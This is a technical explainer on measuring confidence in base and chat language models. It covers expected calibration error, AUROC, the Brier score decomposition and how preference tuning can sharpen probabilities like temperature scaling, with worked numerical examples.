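# Calibration Error and Discrimination in Base and Chat Language Models

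## Base models, chat models and two ways to score confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. When the text ends in a question, researchers treat the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. Confidence can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the confidence values don't match accuracy.

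Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated. Chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and converse, are usually overconfident. This difference in calibration doesn't show whether chat training only inflates confidence, which rescaling can correct, or also removes the differences in confidence that distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

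### From base model to chat model

In pretraining, a base model learns only to predict the next token across a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, notes that such a model continues a prompt rather than answering it. Given only a question, it may well produce another question, because exam papers list questions one after another.

Developers turn the predictor into an assistant by post-training, commonly in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of its own answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs less computation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains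 the model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems or code with software tests, and makes responses that pass the check more likely.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training of one family of open models. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens selected to improve code, maths and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they can handle. The chat versions, called Instruct models, went through all three post-training stages. The team released checkpoints from the end of each stage, so anyone can measure at which stage a property changes. The middle phase of base training deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning, so even the base models were trained on questions with good answers before post-training. Comparing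 base and chat models therefore isolates the effect of post-training but does not measure the full effect of instruction data.

### Confidence as the probability of a letter

Confidence is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions because the whole answer is a single token. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave base models a line announcing a multiple-choice question, the question itself, four options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". They then measured the probability of each letter as the next token. For chat models, they also put this material inside a chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, with "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn. Without that cue, much of the probability could go to a word such as "Sure", which chat models often use to open a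 response, instead of to a letter.

Language models always assign some probability to tokens other than the option letters, so many researchers rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to 1. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) applies the softmax function to the logits (the raw scores) of the option tokens alone. The probability of each option is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. For example, logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for A, B, C and D give probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.64.

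Open-ended questions need another method because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples many responses to the same question, groups them by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together, and uses the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. Another method is to prompt the model to write its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. These methods can give different results for the same model, so a calibration result applies only to a particular model and method of measuring confidence.

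Pretraining lowers a model's log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites a standard result that this loss is lowest on average only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. For example, if a model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time on a two-way choice, lowering the 70% to 60% would cut its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make any correction this easy.

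*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning during post-training encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answer, rather than to match how often each possible answer occurs.

### Expected calibration error

The usual score for calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by their confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each one. In the notation of Guo and colleagues:

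ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right. A score of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

Suppose a model gives 400 answers, 100 each at confidence 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and that 60, 70, 80 and 90 of them are right. Accuracy equals confidence at every level, so ECE is 0. Even if the model's long-run accuracy matched its confidence perfectly, chance would move the observed accuracies by a few points in a new sample of the same size, and the measured ECE would average about 0.03. An ECE difference of that size on a few hundred answers is therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

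ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A wide bin can hold overconfident and underconfident answers whose errors cancel, leaving a small gap or none. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) avoids nearly empty bins by putting an equal number of answers into each of its ten bins. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues calculate ECE from the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so each question contributes four data points, most of them wrong options with low probabilities. Tian and colleagues square each gap before averaging. An ECE of 0.10 can therefore mean different things in two papers, and it is safe to compare a base model with a chat model only when the same team scored both in the same way.

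### AUROC and selective prediction

Discrimination needs a score that ignores the numbers and looks only at their order. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler meaning than its name: draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence. Ties count as half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

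where c⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and c⁻ that of the wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to ECE for exactly the reason that matters here: a confidence signal can be badly scaled and still put answers in a useful order.

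The 400 answers include 300 right ones and 100 wrong ones, which makes 30,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16,500 pairs, and the two tie in 7,000 because they come from the same group. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (16,500 + 3,500) / 30,000, or 0.667. The confidence scores in this example are perfectly calibrated but rank right answers above wrong ones only modestly well.

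A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and gets the same 300 right also has an ECE of 0, since 75% of its answers are right. But its right and wrong answers have the same confidence, so every pair ties and its AUROC is 0.5. A model with the same accuracy that gives 0.9 to each right answer and 0.8 to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1. Its ECE is 0.275, because it is slightly underconfident on the 300 right answers and very overconfident on the 100 wrong ones.

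Tian and colleagues wrote in 2023, in their work on language models, that ECE "completely fails to capture the confidences' discriminative power". They gave the example of a system that guesses at random between two classes and always reports 50% confidence, which has a perfect ECE. They still used ECE, but alongside other measures.

AUROC depends on the mix of questions, though not on the share of right answers. If half of a test's questions are trivial and half are impossible, any model whose confidence separates the two halves will get a high AUROC, even if it cannot pick out errors among questions of similar difficulty. To avoid this, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of confidence in African languages, computes AUROC separately within ten bands of difficulty and averages the results. Comparisons of base and chat models have a related problem, because the chat model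 usually gets some questions right that its base model got wrong. The two AUROCs therefore describe different sets of errors, and a small drop could arise because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

The practical use of a ranking is selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Eusebi and colleagues describe such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those answers. Plotting risk against coverage at different thresholds gives a curve. The model with four levels of confidence is right 75% of the time if it answers everything, 80% if it drops the answers at 0.6, 85% if it keeps only those at 0.8 and above, and 90% if it keeps only the top group, which is a quarter of the questions. The curve is flat for the model with a constant confidence of 0.75, because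 abstaining on random questions does not lower the error rate.

Such curves show how many correct answers a model with a middling AUROC must withhold to reduce its error rate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They found that published AUROCs on realistic factual questions clustered between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the model had to withhold about 28% of its correct answers. In the example with 400 answers, where the AUROC is 0.667, the lowest achievable error rate is 10%, which requires withholding 210 of the 300 correct answers.

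Some papers summarize the curve by the area under it, which depends on both ranking and accuracy. A model that ranks its answers at random scores about 0.85 if it is right 85% of the time, and about 0.75 if it is right 75% of the time. A chat model can therefore score higher by becoming more accurate, even if its ranking gets worse. Tian and colleagues label this area "AUC", which readers can easily mistake for AUROC.

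### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into a single number, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to take the score apart again. For answers grouped by confidence,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

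Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It grows as the confidence levels sort answers into groups that differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it does not depend on the confidence values.

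In the example with four levels, reliability is 0. The groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy of 0.75 by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, so resolution, the mean of the squared differences, is 0.0125. Uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.0125 + 0.1875 = 0.175. The calculations for the other two models follow.

| Confidence given to the 400 answers | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
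|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, matching accuracy | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.175 |
| 0.75 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.9 when right, 0.8 when wrong | 0.275 | 1 | 0.1675 | 0.1875 | 0.1675 |

The model with by far the worst calibration has the best Brier score, because its perfect separation of right from wrong answers outweighs its calibration error. A rise in the Brier score from base to chat model therefore shows that some property got worse, but the score alone doesn't show which one.

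Resolution is also not quite a substitute for AUROC, because it doesn't depend on whether the right answers get the higher confidence. Swapping the two values in the last row, so that wrong answers get 0.9 and right ones 0.8, leaves resolution at 0.1875 but lowers AUROC from 1 to 0. In practice, the Brier score decomposition is also an estimate. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* warns that it requires binned forecasts and gives biased values for its components, a problem it shares with ECE.

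### Which decisions need which property

Keeping risk below a fixed limit requires calibrated confidence scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that tests include an instruction to answer only above a stated confidence t, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that assigns 0.95 confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time will answer and lose an average of 1 point per question. Ranking its answers well doesn't prevent this loss, because the rule compares each confidence score with a fixed threshold, not with the model's other scores.

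The value of a probability also matters when it is shown to a user, because someone who asks one question sees only one number and has nothing to rank it against. Guo and colleagues add that people have a natural feel for probabilities and that other programs may take them as input.

Other decisions depend only on the order of the confidence scores. If a company can afford to have people check a tenth of its model's answers, it sends them the tenth with the lowest confidence. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which answers are sent. In the example with four levels, all 40 answers sent would come from the group at 0.6, and about 16 would be wrong, compared with 10 in a random 40. The constant model's scores wouldn't help the company choose which answers to check.

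Many applications may need either calibrated confidence scores or only a ranking, depending on how they are used. Guo and colleagues suggest that an automated diagnosis system hand control to doctors when its confidence is low. If the doctors have a fixed number of hours, ranking the cases by confidence is enough. If the hospital has promised an error rate below 5%, either the scores must be calibrated or the hospital must test cutoffs on a sample of past diagnoses to find one that meets the target. Testing cutoffs effectively recalibrates the model, and it works only as long as new patients resemble the old ones.

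### Distortion or loss

Two hypotheses could explain how chat training affects confidence. Under the distortion hypothesis, it sharpens the probabilities, shifting them towards the options a model already favours, but mostly preserves the order of its answers. ECE and the reliability term would then rise while AUROC held steady. A single correction fitted on some questions, such as temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, should repair the confidence on others. *Know When You're Wrong* found high ECE despite strong discrimination in the models it tested, and their miscalibration consistently took the form of sharpening. This result favours the distortion hypothesis but doesn't rule out some loss of discrimination, because a chat model can rank its answers well and still rank them less well than its base model did.

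Under the loss hypothesis, answers that once had different confidence end up with the same confidence, or in the wrong order. AUROC would fall, and rescaling the chat model's own confidence could not separate those answers again. Training for accuracy gives a reason to expect some loss. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) observes that a model maximizes accuracy by producing its best answer with probability 1, even when that answer has only a 60% chance of being right. Training for accuracy alone, taken to this limit, would give every answer full confidence, so every pair would be tied and AUROC would be 0.5.

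Information missing from a model's answers may still be present in its internal activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not. On average, post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity, which measures how well they separate the two kinds of text apart from any general bias towards one reply. On a different task, judging whether negated statements are true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Neither task measured a model's confidence in its own answers, but a chat model's answer probabilities could similarly lose information about which answers are right while its activations keep it. Rescaling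 the probabilities would not recover that information, but a method that reads the activations directly might.

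## Which changes to probabilities leave the ranking intact

The distortion hypothesis requires a change that makes confidence values wrong but keeps their order. Many changes do this, and we can derive what they have in common from mathematics alone. Some changes that look just as harmless, including ordinary temperature scaling, can reorder answers.

### Increasing functions of a single score

Replacing each confidence c with f(c) leaves AUROC unchanged if f is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. AUROC depends only on how confidences compare within pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and f preserves both their order and any ties. Selective prediction doesn't change either, because a cutoff of f(t) on the new scores accepts the same answers as a cutoff of t on the old ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build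 a Performant Selective Classifier?* that an increasing function leaves the set of accepted answers the same at every level of coverage.

ECE has no such protection. In the example with 400 answers, confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 matched accuracy perfectly. This function sharpens them:

f(c) = c³ / (c³ + (1 − c)³)

| Accuracy and original confidence | Sharpened confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
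| 0.6 | 0.771 | 0.171 |
| 0.7 | 0.927 | 0.227 |
| 0.8 | 0.985 | 0.185 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.099 |

The average gap is 0.17, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.17. AUROC stays at 0.667. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, reliability rises from 0 to 0.031 while resolution and uncertainty don't change, so the score rises from 0.175 to about 0.206. Only calibration gets worse, and the change is reversible because the same formula with cube roots in place of cubes turns 0.771 back into 0.6 and likewise restores the other values in the table.

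Other increasing functions can produce almost any ECE from 0 to 0.75, while AUROC stays at 0.667. Sharpening harder pushes every confidence towards 1 and ECE towards 0.25, the model's error rate. Squeezing the four values between 0.001 and 0.004 gives an ECE of about 0.75. Squeezing them between 0.751 and 0.754 gives an ECE of less than 0.01 with the usual ten bins, because all the answers then share a bin whose average confidence is close to the overall accuracy.

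Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested language models trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. Each of these activation oracles had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, and write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The oracle built on Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" on essentially every sample and was right 22% of the time, which gave an ECE of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.5. Because its scores were almost all identical, they did not rank its answers, and replacing every "100" with "22" would bring ECE close to 0 and leave AUROC at 0.5.

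### Temperature scaling with more than two options

For a question with two options, the cubic function above is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/3. The top probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing every difference by the same positive number keeps the differences in order, so AUROC doesn't change. This argument doesn't hold for questions with more than two options.

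In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe temperature scaling as raising each option's probability to the power 1/T, then dividing by the total so that the results sum to 1. The options keep their order within the question, so the model gives the same answer. Lowering T also raises the top probability, except where options tie exactly. They prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that can never change a model's answer. But these guarantees apply to one question at a time, whereas AUROC compares answers to different questions.

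Consider two questions with four options each. A model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005, and those of the other 0.48, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.17. It is slightly more confident on the question with the close rival. At T = 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.72, and the order reverses. A formula from Rabanser and Papernot shows why:

top probability at temperature T = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ rⱼ^(1/T))

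Here rⱼ is the original probability of another option divided by that of the top option. Setting T to 0.5 squares each ratio. The close rival's ratio falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, so that rival still holds nearly half of the probability. The three weaker rivals have ratios of about 0.35 to 0.38, which fall to between 0.12 and 0.14. Their combined probability drops from 0.52 to 0.28, and the difference goes to the top option. Sharpening therefore raises the top option's probability more when the remaining probability is spread over several weak rivals than when one close rival holds most of it. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images whose order of confidence is A, B, C at T = 1; B, A, C at T = 0.3; and A, C, B at T = 3.

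Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rabanser and Papernot argue that temperature scaling can reorder only a tiny fraction of inputs, because two questions have equal top probabilities only at isolated temperatures. But once the temperature passes such a point, the pair stays reversed until their top probabilities cross again, so isolated crossings don't imply that few pairs are reversed. Their experiments are better evidence, since temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE on three image classifiers with 100 categories and left selective prediction largely unchanged.

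Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, found a larger effect with more extreme temperatures. The test used ten small image classifiers with ten categories and measured confidence as the gap between the two highest probabilities. Dividing the logits by 2 lowered average AUROC from 0.841 to 0.830, and dividing them by 15 lowered it to 0.789. Cacioli notes that this does not contradict the rule about increasing functions. Temperature acts on all the logits, so the new confidence is not a function of the old confidence alone. If multiple-choice questions behave similarly, a difference of 0.01 in AUROC between a base model and a chat model could come from a change of temperature alone.

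This kind of reordering can be reversed exactly if all four option probabilities are available, since applying T = 2 undoes T = 0.5. The top probabilities alone, 0.51 and 0.72, are not enough, because no increasing function of those two numbers will swap their order. Studies that store only one confidence value per question can therefore mistake a reversible temperature change for a permanent loss of information.

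Temperature scaling can never change which single-letter answer ranks first, but it can change the ranking of answers longer than one token. Language models usually apply temperature to each token in turn, and Mattei and Loureiro show that this is not the same as applying it to whole answers. In a two-token example with their probabilities, the first token is X with probability 0.51 and Y with probability 0.49. After X, the two options for the second token have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. After Y, one continuation has a probability of 0.99. The most likely complete answer starts with Y and has a probability of 0.49, while the best answer starting with X has only 0.26. Sharpening whole answers increases the lead of the answer starting with Y. Sharpening token by token at T = 0.05 instead puts the best answer starting with X ahead, at 0.48 against 0.31.

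### Ties from saturation and rounding

The rule about increasing functions holds only if f is strictly increasing. If f is flat over some range, it gives different confidences in that range the same value. Each new tie between a right and a wrong answer then counts as half a success, whether or not the pair was ranked correctly before.

If the groups at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the running example end up with the same confidence, the merged group contains 240 right and 60 wrong answers. The group at 0.6 still contains 60 right and 40 wrong. The right answer now has the higher confidence in 9,600 of the 30,000 pairs and ties with the wrong answer in 16,800. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (9,600 + 8,400) / 30,000, or 0.60, down from 0.667.

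Strong sharpening followed by rounding can merge different confidences into ties. At T = 0.1, the four confidences become 0.983, 0.9998, 0.999999 and a number even closer to 1. Rounded to whole percentages, they are 98%, 100%, 100% and 100%. The rounding did the damage, since sharpening alone left AUROC unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot list low-precision logits among the practical causes of ties. A researcher who suspects such ties can look at the log-probabilities of the other options, which differ widely between an answer at 0.9998 and one at 0.999999. If training has pushed the logits so far that the computer stores the same value for every answer, printing more digits won't help.

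Some calibration methods create ties by design. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every confidence in a bin with that bin's accuracy. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this lowered AUROC, and attributed the drop to the small number of distinct values left, such as ten. Because a method that achieves an excellent ECE can also remove some of the ranking, a test of whether a chat model has lost discrimination should measure AUROC both before and after applying the method.

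### Different amounts of sharpening in different subjects

The combined ranking can change even if every subject keeps its own ranking. Suppose the groups at 0.6 and 0.8 are answers to history questions, those at 0.7 and 0.9 are answers to medical questions, and training sharpens only the history answers, using the cubic function. The four confidences are then:

| Subject | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
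|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| History | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Medicine | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| History | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

AUROC stays at 0.62 within history and 0.66 within medicine. Over all 400 answers it falls from 0.667 to 0.60, because history answers now rank above medical answers that are more often right. No single increasing function can reverse this, since it would keep the four new values in their new order. Each subject therefore needs its own correction. For example, softening everything with T = 3 would return the history answers to 0.6 and 0.8 but would push the medical ones down to 0.57 and 0.68.

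Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups of questions as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot connect it with ranking through a result by Gollakota and colleagues: a model is strongly multicalibrated when no second predictor can forecast its errors better than its own confidence does. The model in the example above fails this test because a predictor that knew only the subject and the confidence would do better. When a comparison of base and chat models pools many subjects and reports one AUROC, readers cannot tell uneven sharpening from a loss of discrimination within subjects. Reporting AUROC within each subject as well would separate the two.

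### Why post-training might act like a temperature

Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives each response a reward, usually from a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the goal as maximizing

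average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses generated by π. It is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible π follows in a few steps, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. Fix a question x, and let r(y) be the reward for response y. The quantity to maximize is

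Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

subject to the probabilities π(y) summing to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

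The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its total over all responses. The optimum is therefore the reference model's distribution, with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. DPO uses no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it to have the same optimum.

Now suppose that the reward rises with the reference model's own log-probability:

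r(x,y) = a · log π_ref(y|x) + b(x)

where b(x) depends only on the question. Then exp(r/β) is π_ref raised to the power a/β, times a factor that is the same for every response to the question. Dividing by the total removes that factor. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general point, that adding a term that depends only on the question never changes the optimum. What remains is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + a/β)

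This is temperature scaling with T = 1/(1 + a/β). If a is twice β, the exponent is 3. On questions with two possible responses, the result is then exactly the sharpening in the running example. A weaker penalty (smaller β) sharpens more.

So post-training can in principle produce pure distortion, depending on what the reward follows. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) deliberately used the base model's own log-probability, log π_base, as the reward, which is the case a = 1. They were studying how a model can improve by training on its own judgments, and they note that such training cannot create information the model doesn't already have.

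In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human preferences produce a similar reward by accident, because people like familiar, predictable text. They model the reward as the true quality of a response, plus α times its log-probability under the base model, plus a term that depends only on the question. To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, so correctness couldn't explain differences in their helpfulness ratings. They estimated α to be 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

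This is good evidence that raters reward typical text, but it doesn't give a temperature for answers to factual questions. *Verbalized Sampling* measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole response. More importantly, the paper derives behaviour like temperature scaling only among responses of equal true quality. Jokes about coffee may be equally good, but the options of an exam question are not, since only one is right.

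### Rewards that change the ranking

When quality differs, the optimum includes another factor, exp(r_true/β), where r_true is the true quality. Suppose graders reward correctness and this factor is 4 for the right option and 1 for the wrong one. A right answer with probability 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1, which rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. If the answer at 0.6 is wrong, the right option's odds rise from 0.67 to 2.67, and the model switches to it with a confidence of 0.73. Changing the temperature could not do this, because the graders have added information about which answers are right. On the training questions, discrimination and accuracy can both improve. On new questions, the improvement depends on whether what the model learned carries over.

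Reward can also depend on something other than correctness. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one way this can happen. If confident wording is correlated with correct answers in the base model's responses, the reward model will learn to reward confident wording, and training will reinforce it. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options. On the first, its confidence in its answer is 0.8, and both options are worded plainly. On the second, its confidence is 0.6, but its answer is worded assertively, so training multiplies the odds of that answer by 4. The first confidence stays at 0.8, while the second rises to 0.86. The less reliable answer now ranks higher, and rescaling the confidences cannot restore the order, because a correction would have to account for the wording.

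Human preferences have a similar effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) analyses a choice between two responses when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers a response, its probability at the optimum is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β). The study describes this as raising people's preferences to the 10th or 100th power, which corresponds to β of 0.1 or 0.01. With β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, a 60:40 majority among raters becomes a probability of 0.98. If the raters happened to divide in the same proportions as the model's own probabilities, this would again be a pure temperature change, with an exponent of 11. If they divided differently, the ranking would follow the raters' agreement, which may reflect the truth on questions they can check but a popular mistake on harder ones.

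*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) works out the milder case of β = 1, in which training multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the reward model's and rescales them to sum to 1. If both models give one of two options a probability of 0.6, the trained model gives it 0.69. The trained model would be overconfident here even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated, because the penalty makes the reference model's preference count a second time.

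### Other assumptions behind the derivation

The reference model in this derivation is usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, as in Rafailov and colleagues' work, rather than the base model. If preference tuning only changed the temperature, it would preserve whatever ranking the fine-tuned model had, including any damage from fine-tuning. The derivation therefore covers only one stage of turning a base model into a chat model.

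It also concerns complete responses, while calibration tests on multiple-choice questions use the probability of a letter. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to responses that begin with A, spread evenly over six different explanations, and 40% to a single response that begins with B. Doubling the exponent squares each response's probability. The six A responses then have a combined weight of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, against 0.16 for the B response. After normalization, the probability of B rises from 0.40 to 0.73, so the model's answer changes from A to B. The letter probabilities would behave as if they had a temperature of their own only if the probability among the responses beginning with each letter were spread in much the same way.

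Training may not reach the optimum that the formula describes. At the exact optimum, every response with a positive probability under the reference model keeps a positive probability. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty helps keep responses diverse and prevent the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. *ARMOR* (2026) casts doubt on this, pointing out that the penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model but doesn't penalize dropping likely ones. With β = 0.1, moving all of the probability onto an answer that had probability 0.6 under the reference model incurs a penalty of only 0.1 × log(1/0.6), or about 0.05 units of reward. *ARMOR* also tracked the opposite divergence, which does penalize dropped responses, during training. It attributes a sharp rise in that divergence and a fall in performance to this kind of collapse.

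*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward. The penalty only counteracts this objective, and developers have to balance the two by tuning β. The temperature formula is consistent with this, since T approaches 0 and every top probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0 with a fixed positive a. Two-option questions would keep their order throughout in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a real computer would eventually produce ties.

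Finally, the derivation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each question without affecting any other. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, and users ask questions that were not in the training data. A single temperature would apply to new questions only if the sharpening carried over equally to every subject. If a is 0.2 for history and 0.1 for medicine, with β = 0.1, the exponents are 3 and 2, and the ranking across both subjects can fail in the way described above.

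### Three meanings of "recoverable"

Whether someone can recover a chat model's confidence depends on which methods count as recovery. The simplest method applies one rescaling to all questions. A second fits a separate mapping for each subject, using questions with known answers. A third looks for information in the model beyond the answer probabilities. The altered versions of the 400-answer example need different methods.

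| Change to the 400 answers | ECE | AUROC | What restores the original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sharpened with T = 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.667 | One temperature, T = 3 |
| History sharpened with T = 1/3, medicine unchanged | 0.09 | 0.60 | T = 3 for history only |
| All sharpened with T = 0.1, then rounded to whole percentages | 0.25 | 0.60 | The unrounded probabilities |

Restoring calibration with a single rescaling is the strongest support for the distortion hypothesis. The rescaling fits only one number, so any ability to separate right from wrong answers must already have been in the chat model's probabilities. But a good result also has to include AUROC, because one adjustment can make ECE small even if the score contains no information, as with the oracle that always wrote "100".

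Mappings fitted within each subject can repair uneven sharpening, but they also make it easy to credit the model with knowledge that came from the labels. For example, a model might give every answer the same confidence and be right on 90% of 200 history questions and 60% of 200 medical questions. A mapping fitted in each subject assigns 0.9 to the history answers and 0.6 to the medical ones. ECE falls to 0, and AUROC over all 400 answers rises from 0.5 to 0.70, higher than in the original running example. Within each subject, however, right and wrong answers still have the same confidence. Torrielli and colleagues saw the effect on ECE when they fitted calibrators on half of their data. Nearly every confidence method then had a low ECE, even methods that had assigned higher confidence to wrong answers, which they attribute to the calibrator learning from the labels. A study needs to report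 AUROC within subjects to show that a fitted mapping has recovered something from the model.

A model can also retain information that doesn't appear in the confidence researchers measure. Torrielli and colleagues asked their oracles for confidence both as a written number and as one of five labels from "very low" to "very high", and read the probability of each label. On the oracle built on Qwen3-8B, the written number had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while the probability of "very high" had an AUROC of 0.81. "Very high" was the most likely label on almost every sample, so the useful signal was in how much probability the other labels received.

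In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) asked chat models whether a proposed answer was correct, took the probability of "True", and compared it with the same probability for alternative answers. On 2,000 questions, this signal had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.065 for Llama 3.2-3B, against 0.170 for the model's stated confidence. ECE measures calibration, so this result doesn't by itself show that the signal ranks answers better.

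In both results, other output probabilities from the same model supplied information that its stated confidence had left out. If the answer probabilities no longer rank correct answers above wrong ones, a researcher may have to train a classifier on the model's activations, as Rabanser and Papernot recommend for image classifiers whose confidence ranks answers poorly. Such a classifier is also trained on labels, so it can raise AUROC just by detecting which subjects are hard, as the fitted mappings did for the model with constant confidence.

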